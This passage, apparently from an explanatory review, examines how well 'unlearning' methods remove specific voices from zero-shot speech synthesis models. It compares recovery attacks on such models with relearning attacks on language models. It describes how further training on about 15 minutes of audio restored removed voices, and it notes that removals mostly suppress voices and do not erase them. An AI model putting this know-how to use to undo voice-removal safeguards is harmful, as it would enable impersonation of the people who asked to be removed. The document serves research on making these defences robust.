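| After teacher-guided removal | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| Trained further, 15 minutes each | 0.735 | 0.303 | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| Trained further, 1 minute each | 0.162 | 0.226 | 2.8% | 4.6% |

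With 15 minutes of audio per voice, all ten removed voices returned completely, and the copies scored slightly higher than the original model's. However, the model could no longer copy anyone else. Its copies of other people had a similarity score of 0.303, which is within the range for two different speakers. With one minute per voice, the removed voices did not return, and copies of other people were even worse.

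Kim and colleagues conclude that "the original ZS-TTS [zero-shot text-to-speech] model cannot be restored". They argue that the attacker has only built a model of ten particular speakers, and could have done the same with any other text-to-speech model and enough audio.

The first part of this is true, but it is little comfort to the ten speakers, because someone who wants to impersonate one of them doesn't need the model to copy anyone else. The speakers wanted the model to stop using their voices, and after the extra training it spoke in them again as clearly as before.

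The second part is a better argument. If 15 minutes of audio can teach almost any model to speak in someone's voice, the experiment doesn't show whether the edited model had kept any of its earlier ability. To test that, the researchers would have needed to give the same training to a model that had never been able to copy these voices, and compare how fast the two models learned. They report no such comparison.

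It is not obvious which model to use for comparison. Researchers studying language models usually use one retrained without the forgotten material. A retrained VoiceBox would be useless here because it can copy the ten speakers without extra training. A model that selects voices by label might be a fairer comparison, but it would differ from VoiceBox in many other ways.

The failure to recover voices with one minute of audio is encouraging, but it comes from a single run. Kim and colleagues infer that a phone scammer, for example, could not feasibly recover a voice from a short sample. But the run with less audio was also shorter, so the amount of audio may not be the only reason it failed. They also tested nothing between one and 15 minutes, so it is unclear whether the voices would return with an amount in that range.

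If the result holds, the woman with the eight-second voicemail would be safe from this kind of recovery, but a celebrity or a voice actor who has narrated even one audiobook would not.

The result also weakens one of the reasons Kim and colleagues give for editing weights. They argue that filtering or anonymising voices is often insufficient because attackers have other techniques, including "targeted fine-tuning" (further training aimed at a particular result). But further training also undid their own edit when the attacker had enough audio.

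### The easier alternative

Few impersonators would have a reason to recover a removed voice from an edited model. Unedited versions of F5-TTS and StyleTTS2 are public, and they can copy the voice from reference audio without extra training.

At present, an edited model's resistance to recovery makes little difference to someone who can download an unedited one. Recovery would become more attractive if the edited model were much better than the public ones, for instance in a language that they handle badly. It would also matter more if most developers removed voices on request, because unedited models would be harder to find.

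This may be why the newer studies pay little attention to deliberate recovery. In their 2026 work on successive requests, Kim and colleagues assume that the company honestly carries out each removal. They do not study attempts to restore a voice through further training, unusual inputs or interference with the model's internal activity, and they call resistance to such attacks "an important open problem". Lertpetchpun and colleagues leave recovering voices from their edited StyleTTS2 to future work, and Lee and colleagues report no test of recovery for TruS. Protective perturbations looked strong until researchers tried to remove them from the recordings, so the lack of known attacks on these voice-removal methods is not very reassuring.

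### Evidence from language and image models

Researchers have studied recovery more closely in language models than in speech synthesis systems. In a typical experiment, they make a model forget certain facts, train it a little more, and then ask it about those facts again.

*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested this with TOFU, a standard benchmark of facts about invented authors. Models edited with three common methods rapidly regained the forgotten material after further training on it. The paper's own method resisted better, but not as well as retraining without the material. *BLADE* (2026) reports a similar weakness. Its method ranked first of eight in one comparison of forgetting, but both it and the runner-up did worse after further training on the forgotten facts.

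These experiments have the same limitation as the one on VoiceBox, since a model trained on some facts may be learning them again rather than recovering them. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) avoids this by training on harmless data that does not include the forgotten content, but the content still tended to come back. The new data could not have supplied it, so at least some of it must have remained in the weights.

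*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation for why further training can easily reverse unlearning. The researchers broke the model's internal activity down into components, a few of which accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly altered those dominant components and left the minor ones almost unchanged, and further training acted mainly on the same dominant components. The paper proposes changing the minor components too, which may make forgetting last longer.

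Recovery is not always complete. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) made models forget material so that they could act as students for someone to teach. Teaching improved their answers but never restored their original performance, and the shortfall was larger when the researchers had removed 30 to 50 percent of the material. Removing one voice out of thousands is a much smaller change, so this result is only weak evidence that a removed voice would be hard to recover fully.

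In 2023, Kong and Chaudhuri pointed out a possible weakness in a method that trains image generators to steer away from an unwanted style. They thought someone might be able to work out the original model's predictions from the edited model's.

Language models are an imperfect guide to speech models. A language model can state a forgotten fact only if the fact remains somewhere in its weights or the user supplies it. A zero-shot speech model gets the details of a voice from the reference audio each time, so its weights don't need to retain anything about the speaker. It needs only the general ability to copy voices, which the developer deliberately preserves for everyone else. A removed voice should therefore be easier to recover than a forgotten fact.

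### Erasure or suppression

A voice is erased if the model has lost the ability to produce it, and suppressed if the ability remains but something prevents its use. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language models. At the lowest of its three levels, a model stops giving the unwanted answers under ordinary conditions but may still contain the knowledge behind them. At the next level, the knowledge itself is weaker but still partly recoverable. The survey places most methods that train a model to forget at the lowest level, and warns that the absence of unwanted answers does not prove that the knowledge is gone.

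Some of the speech methods are designed only to suppress a voice. TruS does not change the model's weights, and the edits to DiffWave and StyleTTS2 leave the parts that generate the sound unchanged, so those parts can still produce any voice they could before.

Teacher guidance is the method most likely to erase a voice, because it retrains all of VoiceBox. But when Kim and colleagues removed a second speaker, the first speaker's voice came back almost fully, even though the training included none of the first speaker's recordings. Removed facts have returned in a similar way after training on harmless data. This result is stronger evidence against erasure than the 15-minute experiment, because the training could not have taught the model the first speaker's voice.

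CORTIS, a later method by Kim and colleagues, kept the removed voices from returning through five removal requests. It trains a different selection of weights for each speaker, and they found that any two speakers' selections shared only 5 to 20 percent of their weights. This could suggest that each voice has its own place in the network, which the developer could erase.

The overlap between the weights CORTIS selects for different removals doesn't show where the voices are stored. Each selection contains 30 percent of the weights, and two random selections of that size would overlap by about 18 percent on the same measure. CORTIS also avoids weights that mattered for earlier removals, so the overlap would tend to be small wherever the voices were stored. It is useful that removals last through later requests, but those requests were not attempts to recover a voice.

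All these methods suppress a voice, but none has been shown to erase it. Erasing a single voice may be impossible in a model that can copy almost anyone. The edited VoiceBox still copies people who sound like the removed speakers, so it must retain most of what it needs to produce the removed voices. Removing that would probably also stop it from copying people with similar voices.

According to the survey, suppression is adequate under ordinary conditions against people who can only send requests to a company's server, but not against people who can change the model's weights. Some companies fall between these two cases because they train models for their customers, as ElevenLabs does for its professional voice clones. If such a company removed a voice by editing its model, it would also have to check the recordings customers submit for training, or it might restore the voice for a customer.
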